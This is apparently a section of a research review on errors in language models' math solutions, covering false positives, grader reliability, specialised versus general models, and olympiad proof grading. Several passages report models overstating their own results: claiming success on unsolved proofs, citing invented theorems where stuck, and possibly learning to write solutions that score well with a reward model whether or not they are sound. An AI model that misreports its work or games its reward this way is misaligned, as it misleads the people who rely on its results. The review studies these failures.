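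When locating errors in solutions to the school word problems, models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, but they showed no such pattern with calculation errors. If a solution misreads the problem in its first step and the grader notices only when a later step looks odd, the grader may record a logical error. Some of the logical errors in the Omni-MATH count could therefore be misreadings.

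Later models are better graders, but their scores are not all directly comparable with earlier ones. Mang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured against human verdicts on 859 solutions with correct final answers. This is a different F1, which combines the share of sound solutions that Gemini accepted (462 of 555) with the share of accepted solutions that were sound (462 of 471), and does not require Gemini to find the faulty step.

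The solutions that Gemini rejected matter more for counting errors. Human annotators accepted about a quarter of them (93 of 388), and an F1 calculated for the flawed solutions would be 0.85. The annotators accepted 50 of the 94 solutions that Gemini rejected on MATH problems and 18 of the 136 it rejected on OlympiadBench. A count based on Gemini's verdicts would therefore exaggerate the number of errors most on the easier problems. The comparison also did not test whether Gemini assigned errors to the right class.

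The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The annotators could use language models, which may have brought their judgements closer to Gemini's. Experts also often disagree about where an error is, as the discarded solutions in ProcessBench show.

### Why graders miss skipped steps

Recent evidence suggests that graders are especially bad at noticing what a solution leaves out. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They did this in four ways:

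- They removed a necessary fact from the problem.
- They shuffled the steps of the solution.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a model write a circular argument for the answer.

Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a damaged solution received less than 3. The best model, Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4% of the damaged solutions correctly, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5 and 25.2% for o1. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong.

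The models usually detected circular arguments, but many had trouble with shuffled steps. All of them did poorly when a step was missing, although the instructions explained, with examples, that such solutions should lose marks. A group of 195 American adults graded an easier set of solutions. They graded 74.5% of the damaged ones correctly overall, but did little better than the models when a step was missing, with accuracy close to chance.

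Sun and colleagues think that a right answer makes the models less critical. In their working, the models often solved the problem themselves and checked that their answer matched the solution's. When the researchers replaced the internal signals produced by a right answer with those produced by a wrong one, in experiments on open models, many verdicts changed. This bias matters for counts of false positives because every solution counted has a right answer.

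Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution appeals to invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares the answer to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that the text contained the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues call this a forced rationalisation, since the solution never writes the equation. But the solution does describe 20 as the only whole number that makes 60 when combined with its double, which is the same equation in words, and almost any reader could solve it. GPT-6 Astra's grade is too generous for such a badly written solution, but the gap in the argument is small.

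Overlooking deleted steps is a clearer failure, since Sun and colleagues removed only steps they considered essential and checked every damaged solution by hand. If graders also overlook such gaps in ordinary solutions, counts of each kind of fault will include too few jumps. The doctoral students who read solutions for Mang and colleagues probably noticed more gaps than the adults in Sun's experiment, but nobody has measured how many they missed. Jumps made up 16% of the false positives the students counted, and the true share could be considerably higher.

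## How general and math-specialised models compare

Wang and colleagues say that general models make logical errors and skip steps more often than math-specialised models on hard problems. This may well be true of the models they compared, Llama and Qwen2.5-Math. But the two families differ in many ways, and Qwen2.5-Math was better at competition problems, which would tend to lower its false-positive rate even if specialisation itself had no effect. Other studies support the claim only weakly, and one of them found no clear difference between models.

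### How a model is specialised

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how they made math-specialised models from Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models.

They began with further pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The text came to over a trillion tokens and included web pages, books, exam questions, computer code, and problems and solutions that earlier Qwen models had written.

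The team then fine-tuned the new model on worked solutions. An earlier model wrote several solutions to each of about 1.1 million problems, and the team kept some of those with the right final answer. Where a problem had no reference answer, they used a weighted vote among the solutions. This produced 2.5 million training solutions.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which used both a final-answer check and a reward model. To train the reward model, the team collected six solutions to each of 618,000 problems and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. During reinforcement learning, each solution then earned this reward:

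r = σ(0.5m) + (v − 1)

Here m is the reward model's score, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution with m = 2 gets a reward of 0.73 if its answer is right and −0.27 if it is wrong. Every solution with a right answer therefore gets a higher reward than every solution with a wrong one, however good the reasoning behind the wrong answer. The reward model's score only affects how solutions rank among those with right answers and among those with wrong answers.

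This kind of training can raise accuracy considerably. Yang and colleagues give scores for both Qwen2-Math, the previous generation, and the general Qwen2 models it started from. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math scored 84.0% on MATH, against 69.0% for its general counterpart, and 43.0% on OlympiadBench, against 33.2%. It did a little worse on a multiple-choice test of science and engineering subjects, scoring 79.9% against 84.4%.

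The specialised model still wrote unsound solutions. Yang and colleagues print several of its answers to olympiad problems, and at least two are false positives, meaning that the final answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed. One problem asks for the smallest number of integer cubes that add up to 2002²⁰⁰². The model shows that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, while 2002²⁰⁰² leaves a remainder of 4. A sum of three cubes can never leave a remainder of 4, so at least four are needed. The model then notes that a sum of four cubes can leave a remainder of 4 and concludes that the answer is 4, but a matching remainder doesn't prove that four cubes can add up to 2002²⁰⁰².

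That answer is right, but a matching remainder does not show that four suitable cubes exist. For example, 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as some sums of two squares do, but no two squares add up to 21. The missing step is to find the cubes, which can be done by multiplying both sides of 2002 = 10³ + 10³ + 1³ + 1³ by 2002²⁰⁰¹, the cube of 2002⁶⁶⁷.

The other problem is to determine whether a certain kind of polynomial P can exist for which the digit sums of k and P(k) are always both even or both odd. The model's solution reaches the correct answer, "No", but relies on the false claim that a number and its digit sum always have the same parity. For example, 10 is even, but its digits add up to 1. A yes-or-no question is easy to get right by accident. The two examples show that specialised training had not removed serious logical errors, but they are too few to establish how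 often such errors occur.

### Accuracy on hard problems

In 2024, the best math-specialised models were more accurate than the best general models of the time, apart from reasoning models. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models on Omni-MATH, including these:

| Model | Kind | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Math-specialised | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-specialised | 33.2% |
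| GPT-4o | General | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 24.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Math-specialised | 16.1% |

Specialisation did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeekMath-7B, an earlier and smaller specialised model, did worse than all the general models in the table. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the same size but beat GPT-4o, so training quality evidently mattered a lot.

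Some of the problems had been online for years, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised them. They gave each model part of a problem and its solution and tested whether it could reproduce the next five tokens exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-72B did so for 31 of the 4,428 problems, and GPT-4o for about 2. The specialised model's lead over GPT-4o is about 250 problems, so memorisation of this kind explains very little of it. The test would not detect a model that remembered a problem's method or answer but not its exact wording.

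o1-mini's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-72B was about four times as large as Qwen2.5-Math-72B's lead over GPT-4o. Training a model to reason at length thus made more difference than specialising it, and general models have since gained the most from this. GPT-5.5, a general model, gets nearly full marks on the AIME and the USA Math Olympiad. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had solved 9 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when it wrote one solution to each. A model no longer has to be a mathematics specialist to do well in these contests. But the two models are about two years apart, so their scores do not show what specialisation would add to a current model.

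### The comparison on AIME problems

Accuracy alone cannot show which kind of model reasons more soundly. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Each model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and Alibaba's reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B selected the one it scored highest. A program checked the final answer, and if it was correct, people read the solution.

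Wang and colleagues compared four models in this way and published the false-positive rates only as a chart. They describe the general models' rates as significantly higher than the specialised models'. Even the smallest specialised model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B. They attribute the difference mainly to Llama's more frequent logical errors and jumps in reasoning.

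The small model's result is less surprising than its size suggests, because it was better at competition mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B, which had more than 40 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues report that the small model scored 75.8% on MATH and 38.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 65.7% and 27.7% for Llama.

Greater strength alone would tend to lower a model's false-positive rate, for the same reason that the rate is usually lower on easier problems. If 2% of unsound attempts end in the right answer, the rate is about 4% for a model that reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts and about 15% for one that does so in 10%. Using a reward model to choose the best of 256 solutions changes these numbers, but there are still fewer sound solutions to choose from when the model being tested rarely writes one.

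The finding would still have given someone choosing between those two models in early 2025 good reason to trust the specialised model's right answers more. But the higher rate may reflect weaker mathematical ability overall, which better general training could also have improved.

Gao and colleagues' analysis of errors on Omni-MATH agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. GPT-4o made more logical and calculation errors than the math-specialised models. Gao and colleagues conclude that specialised training is essential for olympiad mathematics, but o1-mini made fewer errors of every kind than any of the specialised models. Compared with other models, Qwen2.5-Math-72B also wrote more steps that contributed nothing to the solution.

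This is only indirect evidence about false positives, because the count comes mostly from solutions with wrong answers and leaves out skipped steps. GPT-4o also got fewer answers right than the best specialised models, so one would expect it to make more errors anyway. However, GPT-4o also labelled its own solutions. If it tends to overlook its own mistakes, the true difference is larger than the published one.

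### Studies that found smaller differences or none

The evidence from ProcessBench is harder to reconcile with the claim. Zheng and colleagues calculated the share of right answers with unsound solutions for each model and found that no model had a notably higher rate than the others. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the solutions came from eight models:

- two general Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters
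- four general Qwen models, two from the Qwen2 series and two from Qwen2.5
- two math-specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B

If general models were much less sound on hard problems, the two Llamas should stand out here. Wang and colleagues' tests also included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

However, ProcessBench is too small to rule out a moderate difference between individual models. Its Omni-MATH part has only about 62 right answers per model, so two models' rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Zheng and colleagues publish the rates for individual models as a chart, and the word "notably" allows for some variation.

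Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, studied a different question, which is whether specialised models become sounder as they become more accurate. They had ten models fine-tuned for mathematics write 100 solutions to each MATH problem. A separate model, ReasonEval, gave every step a validity score from 0 to 1, and Xia and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if its lowest-scoring step was below 0.25. These are the results for seven of the models:

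| Model | Right final answers | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B, version 1.0 | 8.9% | 34.4% |
| WizardMath 13B | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Abel 13B | 15.2% | 29.8% |
| WizardMath 70B | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Abel 70B | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Abel 7B, version 002 | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| WizardMath 7B, version 1.1 | 31.0% | 16.7% |

The rate falls as accuracy rises to about 19%, then stays near 20%, perhaps because the more accurate models also get more of the harder problems right.

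Only four of the seven models are on the flat part of this curve, and all of them are weak by later standards. The models in ProcessBench were generally much stronger, yet their pooled rate on MATH was 18.8%. This is consistent with the rate levelling off, although the two studies graded solutions differently.

People checked the solutions of two of the models, Abel 13B and WizardMath 13B, and found rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to the automatic estimates of 29.8% and 31.3%. This agreement is weaker evidence for the estimates because Xia and colleagues used the human results to help choose the threshold of 0.25. A fairer test would have checked the estimates for models that were not used to choose the threshold.

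Xia and colleagues tested no general models, so their study cannot show whether general or math-specialised models are sounder, but it does show how much specialised models differ from one another. Version 1.0 of WizardMath 7B, built on Meta's Llama 2, had twice the false-positive rate of version 1.1, built on a model from the French company Mistral. The newer version may also have had better training data, but the rate also fell between the Llama-based and Mistral-based versions of Abel, from 31.8% to 22.8%. Xia and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model has a large effect.

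### Other explanations for the difference

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, all the general models were Meta's Llamas and all the math-specialised models were Alibaba's Qwens. The two companies chose different training text and tuned their models differently, so the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the other differences between the two families.

General models also vary widely, so one family cannot represent them all. On the challenge set that Mang and colleagues put together, o4-mini's false-positive rate was more than three times GPT-5's.

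The reward model could also have biased the comparison towards Qwen. Yang and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B from one of their own fine-tuned models and trained it on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math, so it may be better at identifying sound work in Qwen's style than in Llama's. If so, when it selected solutions for people to read, it would have picked the soundest ones less reliably from Llama's than from Qwen's.

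The bias could also run the other way. Alibaba used the same reward model to train the Qwen2.5-Math models, which may have learned to write solutions that score highly whether or not they are sound. High scores would then be a less reliable sign of quality for Qwen's solutions than for Llama's. Wang and colleagues could have settled this by also reading right answers picked at random rather than by a reward model.

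Each rate is also probably based on few solutions. Yang and colleagues report that the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math solved 10, 10 and 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, using the same reward model and 256 solutions per problem. At that success rate, each would answer 30 to 39 of the 90 problems correctly, and Llama would probably answer fewer.

Suppose 10 of one model's 30 right answers are false positives, and 15 of another model's 30. The rates are 33% and 50%, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. With 30 right answers each, the rates would have to differ by about 27 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Some of the differences in Wang and colleagues' chart may be large enough, but the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

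### Exposure to past contests

Specialised models may have seen more of the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (specialised) | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
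| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Neither Qwen model could complete any problems from the 2025 AIME, presumably because Alibaba released both before the exam took place. The results for the older sets suggest that the models had been trained on many of their problems, and that specialisation added to this exposure.

In one example, the general Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", the exact wording in MATH500, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. Given only the first 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

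Yang and colleagues at Alibaba had tried to prevent this by removing training text that shared long sequences of words with the test sets. They filtered the pretraining text against sets such as GSM8K and MATH, and the later training data against a longer list that includes the 2024 AIME. That list does not name the 2022 and 2023 AIME contests, which supplied 60 of the 90 problems in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The filter for MATH evidently missed many copies, or the general model had already learned the problems before specialisation began.

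Exposure could raise or lower the false-positive rate. A model that has memorised a whole published solution can reproduce sound working that it could not have found by itself, which would lower its rate. If it has memorised only the answer, it may attach that answer to faulty working and produce a miracle step. The MATH500 example shows that Qwen models can sometimes recall a problem in full, so their apparent soundness on old contests may be partly due to memorisation. Repeating the comparison on contests held after the models' release would be an easy way to check this.

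### Effects of the grading rules

Wang and colleagues applied the same definitions to both kinds of model, so the difference does not come from a stricter standard for one group. It may still partly reflect how the models write. Qwen2.5-Math learned from millions of worked solutions and may write out more of its calculations than a general model does. Annotators would then find fewer skipped steps in its solutions, even if both models did the same amount of working before answering. The fuller solution is still better for a reader who wants to check the result.

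Grading rules matter more when comparing this study with ProcessBench, which counts harmless slips that Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore. Suppose that 10% of one model's right answers and 30% of another's contain a serious error, and that a further 25% of each model's right answers contain only harmless slips. The second model's error rate is three times the first's if harmless slips are ignored, but only about 1.6 times (55% against 35%) if they are counted, and the difference is then harder to detect in a small sample.

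The solutions also differed between the studies. ProcessBench contains ordinary samples from each model, while Wang and colleagues graded only the solution that a reward model had ranked first out of 256. Both results could therefore be correct, since Llama and Qwen might make similar errors in ordinary use but differ when Qwen's own reward model selects the solution.

### General models are better at finding errors when prompted

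ProcessBench does allow a comparison within one family, but of a different skill, finding the first error in other models' solutions. The general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an average F1 of 61.2 across the four problem sets, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored only 45.5. The smaller versions differed in the same direction. The table also shows the two parts of the score for Omni-MATH:

| Model | Average F1 | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
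|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 6.9% | 88.0% |

At 72 billion parameters, the specialised model found only about half as many errors as the general one and accepted slightly more of the sound solutions. It was too biased towards judging solutions correct. Neither of the smaller models would be much use as a grader, and they are harder to compare because the general one also rejected or misjudged most of the sound solutions.

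Solving a problem and checking someone else's solution are different tasks, so a specialised model that is worse at checking does not necessarily make more errors in its own solutions. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) gives examples from ProcessBench in which a tutor based on GPT-4 succeeded at only one of the two tasks. In one, it solved a problem correctly but misidentified the step where another solution first went wrong. In another, it failed to solve a problem about sums of cubes but correctly judged every step of a sound solution to it.

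The specialised model may have scored poorly more because the task was unfamiliar than because it lacked mathematical knowledge. It had been trained to write solutions rather than to criticise them paragraph by paragraph, as the test required. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, a large collection of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong, its average F1 rose from 19.9 to 56.5. That is higher than the score of the prompted general model of the same size and close to that of the 72-billion-parameter one.

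Xia and colleagues trained several models on the same collection and found that specialisation, if anything, helped. They tested the models on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained an error, and measured the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sound solution above a randomly chosen flawed one. This was 79.5% for Llama 2 7B and 81.9% for the WizardMath model built on it. It was 85.1% for Mistral 7B, and 86.2% and 87.5% for two specialised models built on it. These gains are too small to be sure of with 159 solutions, but they give no sign that specialisation makes a model worse at recognising errors once it has been trained to do so.

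The two kinds of test may also explain why studies disagree about whether better problem solvers are better graders. Srivatsa and colleagues prompted models to find errors and concluded that problem-solving ability has little bearing on how well they do it. Xia and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on MATH usually became better at detecting errors after training. Mathematical ability may help only when a model has also learned to use it to check solutions.

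### A comparison that would isolate specialisation

To find out whether specialisation makes solutions sounder, researchers would need to take two copies of the same base model and train one further on mathematics and the other, by an equal amount, on general text. If the second copy got no further training, any difference could come from the amount of training rather than its subject. Testing the models after each stage of training would also show whether any benefit comes from the mathematical text, the worked solutions or the reinforcement learning.

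Both models should then solve problems that neither could have seen. Annotators should read solutions that reach the right answer, without knowing which model wrote them. These should be either ordinary samples from both models or samples chosen by the same independent reward model. Annotators should also apply the same rule for harmless slips and the same standard for how much detail a solution needs.

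The specialised model would probably solve more of the problems, which would lower its false-positive rate, as in the comparison with Llama. Researchers could test whether greater accuracy fully explains the lower rate by comparing the models on problems that they are about equally likely to solve soundly. If the specialised model still had fewer false positives, that would mean its unsound attempts are less likely to end in a right answer.

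Annotators would have to read about 290 solutions with right answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30%. A model that solves 30% of AIME problems on one attempt would need almost 1,000 problems to produce that many, and the contest has only 30 a year. Collecting several solutions to each problem would help, but less than collecting the same number of solutions to different problems, because a model often repeats its mistakes.

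The published ProcessBench data allow a rougher test, because they record which model wrote each solution, whether its final answer is right, and where the first error occurs. If each of the eight models contributed equally, the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts should contain about 250 right answers from the two general Qwen2.5 models and about as many from their specialised counterparts. With samples of that size, a gap of about nine percentage points or more between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The models' different success rates would still complicate the result, but the test would compare general and specialised models from one family on solutions that experts have already read.

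## Errors when the whole proof is graded

Many olympiad and research problems ask for a proof of a stated result. These problems have no final answer to check, so someone has to read every attempt, and the error counts include solutions that an answer check would have rejected. In early 2025, graders mostly found unjustified steps and invented facts. The best models now get full marks at olympiads, and when they fail on harder problems, it is often because they never found the main idea.

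### How a proof earns its marks

Olympiad graders give each proof up to seven points and decide beforehand which parts of the argument earn them. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote a marking scheme for each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), because the organisers publish none.

Problem 1 is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd n. The grading scheme gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula so that one can bound it, two for the bound, and one for choosing how large n must be.

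The proof is short. If the digits are numbered from the right, starting at 0, digit i is the whole part of r/(2n)ⁱ, where r is the remainder when nᵏ is divided by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. Both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so r is too, and r is not 0 because nᵏ is odd. The digit is therefore at least the whole part of n/2ⁱ, which exceeds d once n is large enough. This bound gets weaker as i grows, so the proof also needs the fact that nᵏ has at most k digits. That follows immediately from nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ, but a solution that left it out lost the last point.

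Two judges marked each solution. They also recorded the first error and put it into one of four classes:

- Logic: a fallacy or an unjustified leap.
- Assumption: an unproven or false assumption that later steps rely on.
- Creativity: a wrong strategy, because the model never found the right approach.
- Algebra or arithmetic: a serious miscalculation.

The logic class combines what Wang and colleagues call logical errors and jumps in reasoning, so these results cannot show which of the two is more common. Most errors in the assumption class would also count as logical errors under their definitions. They have no class for "failure of creativity", a label that describes why a proof failed rather than what is wrong with a particular line.

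### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Eleven reasoning models tried each problem four times. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less and produced only one complete proof in 168 attempts. Nearly all the points came from the two easiest problems.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", although every model's prompt included an instruction not to skip important steps. The algebra was mostly correct. The original DeepSeek-R1 miscalculated more often than the other models, but the May version made no critical computational mistakes.

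Petrov and colleagues print a logical error by Claude 3.7 on Problem 2. In effect, the problem gives n distinct nonzero real roots and a number k smaller than n. The task is to show that some k of these roots are the roots of a degree-k polynomial with no zero coefficient. Claude fixes k − 1 of the roots and considers two candidates for the last one. It correctly shows that if both candidates make the same coefficient zero, the polynomial with the k − 1 fixed roots has two neighbouring zero coefficients. It then writes "Continuing this logic" and concludes that all the coefficients would be zero, which is impossible.

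The judges objected to this leap from one pair of coefficients to all of them. The leap can be justified, because a polynomial with distinct non-zero real roots never has two neighbouring zero coefficients. But the proof has another gap, since the two candidates for the last root might each produce a zero coefficient in a different place. Suppose the roots are 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, k is 3, and the model fixes 1 and 2. Adding −3 gives x³ − 7x + 6, which has no x² term. Adding −2/3 gives x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3, which has no x term. Neither candidate works, so Claude's claim that a suitable last root always exists is false. The roots 1, −3 and −2/3 would work, but the model never changes the roots it fixed at the start.

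Human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2. Some models also wrote as if a program would check the answer. On Problem 5, which asks for all values of k that meet a condition, QwQ-32B correctly found that every even number does, but put only the number 2 in its answer box.

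### Invented facts on shortlisted problems

In April 2025, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues reported even worse results in *Brains vs. Bytes*, which tested five models on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2009 and 2023. Seven evaluators read the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions correct, ahead of o3-mini (3.3%) and o1 (1.9%). Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini produced no correct solutions.

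The evaluators labelled every fallacy in a flawed solution, using six types:

- Proof by example: a few cases stand in for a general argument.
- Proposal without verification: the model suggests a method but gives no reason why it works.
- Inventing wrong facts: the model relies on a theorem or definition that does not exist.
- Begging the question, also called circular reasoning.
- Solution by trial and error: the model guesses and does not rule out alternatives.
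- Calculation mistakes, if they are serious enough to undermine the conclusion.

Invented facts were the most frequent fallacy for four of the five models and the second most frequent for the other. Proposals without verification came second overall. Either can take the place of a hard step. For example, a model that has no argument for a step can cite a made-up theorem instead of leaving a gap, and an annotator would then record a false statement rather than an omission.

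Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate guessing with a problem that asks for all functions f on the real numbers with f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). The model finds that f(x) = kx works and gives it as the solution without proving that there are no others. That proof takes only a few lines. Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x·f(x), so f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²), and therefore f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Then f((x + 1)²) equals both (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1)) and x·f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1). Equating these gives f(x) = x·f(1), so there are no other solutions.

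A check of the final answer alone would have passed that solution. Among the shortlisted problems that have a final answer, 12.5% of o1's correct answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a correct solution, and none of the other models' correct answers did. The samples were probably tiny, since the published percentages are consistent with 1 correct solution among 8 correct answers for o1 and 2 among 14 for o3-mini.

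### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems by six reasoning models of mid-2025, and human judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. That rate is far above the earlier results, partly because the organisers picked contests on which they expected models to succeed about half the time.

The 13 judges marked each proof correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven, and incorrect otherwise. They could forgive a small slip or an easily settled edge case. They had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obviously so, or that outlined a long calculation without doing it. The models had been instructed not to skip any steps, so the judges were to assume that a model could not derive a step it called trivial.

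Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives a p of about 5%. Judges disagreed mostly because one had overlooked an error, so some proofs marked correct probably contain errors too.

When a valid proof is required, accuracy falls by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for o3 on 112 problems from four contests that check only answers. These figures appear to be percentage points, not shares of the right answers. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reproduces scores from the same four contests, where o3 answered 87.6% of the problems correctly but gave a correct proof for only 59.5%. The difference is about 28 points, so about 32% of o3's right answers were false positives, meaning they lacked a correct proof.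 The same calculation gives about 9% for Gemini, which had almost the same accuracy on answers.

The judges did not count errors by type, but they described some typical ones. Models often reversed inequalities. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 showed that a sum is at least 3 − T/3 and that T is at least 3, then concluded that the sum is at least 2. This does not follow, because 3 − T/3 decreases as T increases. Grok 3 Mini tested a geometry claim on an example triangle, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and declared the claim true for all acute-angled triangles.

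In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem, G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often in proofs that had nothing to do with geometry. The citations appeared where the model seemed to be stuck. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

### From a third of the marks to full marks

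Public models still did poorly at the IMO in July 2025. Henkel reports that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31.55% of the marks. Unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points, or 83%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both solved the same five problems, which were no harder than those AI systems could already solve, but not the sixth, which was much harder.

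By the 2026 USAMO, the best public model was close to a perfect score. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* lists GPT-5.4 at 95.24% (40 points out of 42), Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%. GPT-5.4's only significant failure was an invalid counterexample on Problem 5.

RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 got full marks at the 2026 IMO in July (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). RedNote submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei announced the same score for its own system (InternetUA, 2026, *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score.

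A perfect score leaves no errors to classify, so recent evidence about what models get wrong has to come from harder problems.

### What goes wrong in olympiad combinatorics

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 65.4%. A judge model gave each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. People reviewed 50 of its marks and accepted 45, found 4 debatable and rejected 1. The judge model did much better than the automatic grading Petrov and colleagues tried a year earlier, when o3-mini gave its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points out of 42 and human judges gave them 0.9.

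Of the 4,000 proofs, 2,945 got less than full marks or could not be scored. Each of these received one main fault:

| Main fault | All ten models | GPT-5.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 1,213 (41%) | 85 (49%) | 180 (50%) |
| Wrong mathematical target | 588 (20%) | 32 (18%) | 75 (21%) |
| Nothing that could be scored | 324 (11%) | 0 | 21 (6%) |
| False lemma | 290 (10%) | 23 (13%) | 19 (5%) |
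| Faulty induction | 202 (7%) | 14 (8%) | 15 (4%) |
| Unjustified leap | 144 (5%) | 8 (5%) | 23 (6%) |
| Incomplete case analysis | 114 (4%) | 9 (5%) | 8 (2%) |
| Other | 70 (2%) | 3 (2%) | 22 (6%) |

A solution with a "missing core mechanism" lacks the central idea, such as a quantity that stays constant throughout a process. One with a "wrong mathematical target" proves a different statement or reaches a wrong value.

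Unjustified leaps and incomplete case analyses together account for only 9% of the faults, but the largest class, missing mechanisms, also contains many gaps. A model that makes some correct observations and then states the conclusion without the central idea has skipped an essential step. The true share of gaps could be anywhere from 9% to 50%, the figure if every missing mechanism counts as a gap, because the label records why a proof failed but gives little information about how the failure appears in the text.

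The table gives little sign that gaps become more typical as models improve. GPT-5.5 failed on 174 of its 400 proofs and Gemma, the weakest of the ten models, on 363. The central idea was missing from about half of each model's failed proofs, and the share of unjustified leaps was also similar. False lemmas, faulty inductions and incomplete cases were about as numerous for GPT-5.5 (46) as for Gemma (42), perhaps because a model has to get some way into a proof before it can make these mistakes.

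A proof that scores 6, close to full marks, is nearly complete, so it usually lacks only a local justification. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the faults by score, but they print one such proof by GPT-5.5.

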